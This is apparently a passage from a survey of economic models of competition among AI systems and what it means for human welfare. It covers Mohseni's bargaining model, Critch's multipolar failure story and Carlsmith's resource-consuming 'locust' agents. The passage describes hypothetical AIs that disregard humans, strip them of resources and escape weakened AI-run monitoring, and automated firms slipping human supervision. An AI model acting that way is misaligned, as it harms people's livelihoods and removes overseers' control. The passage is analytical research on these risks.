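Pinter's firms always need workers, but *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines what happens to people if AI stops needing them. In the model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources, and humans get a share $x$. Without human cooperation, the AI can produce a fraction $\theta$ of what it could produce with cooperation. The AI depends on people completely at $\theta=0$ and doesn't need them at $\theta=1$.

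Suppose several AIs that care nothing for people bid for their cooperation, and only one can have it. The winner produces $\kappa(1-x)$, where $\kappa$ is its capability, and the losers produce $\kappa\theta$. The AIs raise their bids until winning is no better than losing, so

$$\kappa(1-x)=\kappa\theta,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x=1-\theta.$$

When AIs bid against each other for people's cooperation, people receive its full value. But that value falls to zero as the AIs become independent of people, however many AIs are bidding.

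For example, if AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people need a fifth of the resources to match their pre-AI payoff of 0.63.

| AI's independence, θ | Human share after bidding | Human payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

People can refuse a bad offer, but refusing may still leave them with less than they had before AI, because AIs can outbid them for land and energy.

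Competition among people weakens their bargaining position. If an AI can buy the same thing from several groups of people, the groups undercut one another until each is no better off than it would be without a deal. A small group that controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, may prosper while everybody else falls behind.

Once AIs no longer need people, trade cannot keep people as well off as before, and Mohseni argues that competition among AIs also makes care for people hard to sustain. Whatever one AI gives to humans benefits every AI that cares about them, so each prefers that others give. In equilibrium, an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given all it has. If AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, the generous ones grow more slowly than the rest. A single AI that cares too little is then enough to shrink the human share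 until people are no better off than before AI, and possibly worse off.

How much care is too little depends on capability. Suppose an AI gives weight $\alpha$ to the human payoff and $1-\alpha$ to its own output. With the productivity in the example, the threshold for $\alpha$ is 0.84 when $\kappa$ is 10 and 0.98 when $\kappa$ is 100. (The exact numbers depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs.)

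Penalties can stop uncaring AIs from spreading. If caring AIs leave people a fifth of the resources, the chance of catching an uncaring one, multiplied by the fraction of its resources it forfeits, must be at least a fifth. When the monitors are AIs from the same population, penalties can fail. Suppose honest monitors catch 80 per cent of offenders and take half their resources. This is enough while fewer than half of the AIs are uncaring, but above that point the uncaring ones take over.

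These conclusions assume that AI will eventually stop depending on people. Mohseni does not prove this and accepts that new kinds of human work might keep appearing. The requirement for near-perfect care also assumes that AIs can always use more resources. An AI with modest goals might have little reason to take anything from people.

Property is less secure in the model than in the welfare theorem, because people may lose some of what they own if bargaining fails. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that humans could live on income from their property under a law that all parties accept. Mohseni replies that somebody has to enforce the law, and if the enforcer is an AI, people again depend on how much it cares about them.

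### Stronger agents that buy nothing from weaker ones

Powerful AI might also leave people about as well off as before, because people and AI stop trading with each other. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models agents, human or artificial, that each choose what fraction of their money to spend with every supplier, including themselves, and never change those fractions. The total amount of money is fixed, and a dollar spent with a given supplier always buys the same utility. An agent's long-run utility therefore depends on both how much money it ends up holding and what each dollar buys.

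Suppose agents A and B each start with half of the money. Each gets 1 from a dollar spent on its own products and 1.9 from a dollar spent on the other's.

| What they do | A's utility per round | B's utility per round |
|---|---|---|
| Neither buys from the other | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Each spends everything with the other | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B spends everything with A, and A buys nothing from B | 1.00 | 0 |

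In the last row, A ends up with all the money. Each agent would rather keep its money than buy from the other in return, so the only equilibrium is not to trade, although trade would nearly double both agents' utility. Cai and colleagues prove that two agents trade in equilibrium only if each gets at least twice as much utility from spending a dollar with the other as from keeping it. Even then, not trading is also an equilibrium.

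They then consider two stronger and two weaker agents, where any buyer gets more from a dollar spent with a stronger agent than with a weaker one. The stronger agents have no reason to buy from the weaker ones, so any money a weaker agent spends with them never comes back. The two groups don't trade with each other in any equilibrium, so the weaker agents get nothing from the stronger ones' abilities.

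This result depends on fixed prices. In an ordinary market, agents that were running out of money would lower their prices until a dollar spent with them bought more than a dollar spent elsewhere, and richer agents would start buying from them again. The model rules this out by fixing what a dollar buys, so the inefficient equilibria do not contradict the welfare theorem. The model also leaves out land and energy, so its weaker agents can keep trading among themselves, whereas the humans Mohseni describes may lose the resources they need to do that.

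### Crowding a shared resource

Agents can also interfere with one another when they share a resource that no price rations. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) simulated seven agents built from small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters. In each round, every agent either tried to use a shared resource, such as a set of charging points, or held back. The resource could serve between one and six agents at a time. Each agent's model predicted the next demand figure from recent ones, and software turned this prediction into a probability that the agent would try to use the resource. Some agents tended to act on the prediction, and others to do the opposite.

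Johnson compared five kinds of population. In the simplest, identical agents decided independently. The others added learning from experience, a mixture of models, or both, and the most sophisticated agents also formed groups with others of similar habits. When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, the simplest population overloaded it least often. When it could serve more, the sophisticated populations did best and overload almost disappeared. Grouping reduced overload when the resource was scarce but increased it when the resource was abundant. With 15 agents, overload fell by 12 percentage points when there were 6 places and rose by 9 points when there were 10.

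The comparison favours the simple agents because Johnson set their probability of trying equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents, so that average demand matched capacity. When there is one place, seven such agents overload it 26 per cent of the time, compared with 91.5 per cent for the most sophisticated population. A real device could behave like the simple agents only if someone gave it the capacity and the number of rivals.

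The win rates also need careful interpretation, because an agent that stayed away from an overloaded resource counted as a winner. When the resource had only one place, the sophisticated agents that followed their models' predictions won 84 per cent of the time. But the resource was overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds, so nearly all of these wins came from staying away.

Aligning each agent with its owner would not prevent this kind of failure. Every car's agent could serve its driver faithfully and the charging points could still overload, because no agent bears the harm that its attempt to charge causes the others. A price for each attempt could correct that.

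### Does competition wear away human values?

The AI researchers Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano have debated whether competition could ruin the future for people even if AI systems are fairly well aligned with their owners. Critch describes a *multipolar failure*, a disaster that arises from the combined actions of many AI systems, none of which is in control. In his story, automated companies trade increasingly with one another until they no longer need human input. Each board lets its automated chief executive act with less supervision, because slower companies lose business. Every board wants all the companies to slow down, but the boards fail to reach an agreement. The companies gradually use up the farmland, water and air that people need and machines do not.

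Christiano replies that competition explains why firms produce and invest so much, but not why the proceeds never reach their shareholders. An aligned firm could compete just as hard and then use its wealth as its owners wished. If food ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure food as other systems worked to build factories. In his view, a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting from what the board really wants is misaligned, and the remedy is to align each system better.

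They disagree partly about how much it costs to look after people. Suppose some firms reinvest everything and grow by 10 per cent a year, while others that start at the same size spend 1 per cent of their gains on people and grow by 9.9 per cent. The second group would take about 760 years to fall to half the size of the first. Critch agrees that the long-run cost is tiny, but he thinks firms that ignore human values could gain a decisive lead early in a fast transition. He also warns that treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect is unsafe, because small shortfalls can compound over many decisions.

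If every AI agent shared its owner's utility function and the conditions of the welfare theorem held, no feasible change could benefit one owner without harming another. A future that all the owners regret can therefore happen only if one of those conditions fails. One does fail in Critch's story, because the companies do not pay for the air and water they use up. In the same discussion, another participant pointed out that a firm can raise its share price by poisoning the society its shareholders live in. Christiano's reply is strongest for people who own part of the automated economy. People who own nothing and have nothing to sell could do badly even if every system served its owner perfectly.

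Another argument against Critch is that a few governments could stop the slide towards human extinction. If their own AI advisers were honest, these governments would learn of the danger in time, and they are powerful enough to limit companies and few enough to bargain with one another. Critch was not persuaded, and put the chance of a race between cultures causing human extinction this century at at least 10 per cent.

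The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks such discussions often conflate two problems. The first is arms races, which leave every side worse off and so give all sides a reason to negotiate. He is optimistic that better technology will help them do it. He worries more about the second problem, where having good values is itself a disadvantage. Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption* holds that agents with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals and differ only in how they use what they win. Carlsmith's counterexample is an agent he compares to a locust, which wants only to spread and consume as fast as possible. It would burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy would lose it by copying this strategy, and could not persuade the locust to stop, because the locust wants to burn resources.

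This argument does not depend on human workers remaining competitive. A parent can hire a guard to protect her children, and the guard's work then serves her values. AI labour could serve human values in the same way, but agents serving those values might still lose to agents that seek only to consume as many resources as possible.

Carlsmith proposes preventing such agents from being created or becoming powerful, but admits that the control this requires could itself become tyrannical. The danger also depends on whether attack is easier than defence. One critic, guessing about technology that does not exist, put the chance that defence is easier in space at about 80 per cent, and estimated that unrestrained competition with locusts would reduce the future's value by about 20 per cent.

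### What changes from the advice game

The advice game assumes that a person makes the final choice, that the agents' utility functions stay fixed, and that people's choices do not directly affect one another. The economic models differ in which of these assumptions they drop.

| Model | Does a person make the final choice? | Are the agents' aims fixed? | Externalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinter | No, the agent decides how to use the capacity | Yes | Diversion raises everyone's risk of disaster |
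| Mohseni | No, humans and AI bargain | Not across the population, since less caring AIs can spread | One AI's gifts to people benefit other AIs |
| Cai and colleagues | Only over their own spending | Yes | One agent's spending pattern changes how much money others hold |
| Johnson | No | Yes, though some agents' habits change | Each attempt adds to the crowding |

In Critch's story, people also give up the final say over decisions, the companies' aims drift, and their production destroys resources that everyone needs. Carlsmith's locusts can win without changing their aims, by taking resources that others would have used.

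The proof for the advice game depends on the user making the final choice. Because she can ignore all the other agents, one agent that switches to the most helpful conversation rule can guarantee her the aligned benchmark. This step fails when people lose the final choice, as they do in an economy where they cannot ignore an agent that outbids them for land.

Competition for resources can also break the market alignment condition. The two drug makers' biases cancelled because each prescription earned a bonus for exactly one of them. AIs that neither need people nor care about them also compete, but they would all gain by dividing the human share among themselves. If every agent prefers a change that hurts the user, the alignment error is at least half of the user's loss. In the example based on Mohseni's model, people lose 0.63 when their share of the resources falls from a fifth to zero,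 so the error is at least 0.31, and adding more such AIs cannot reduce it.
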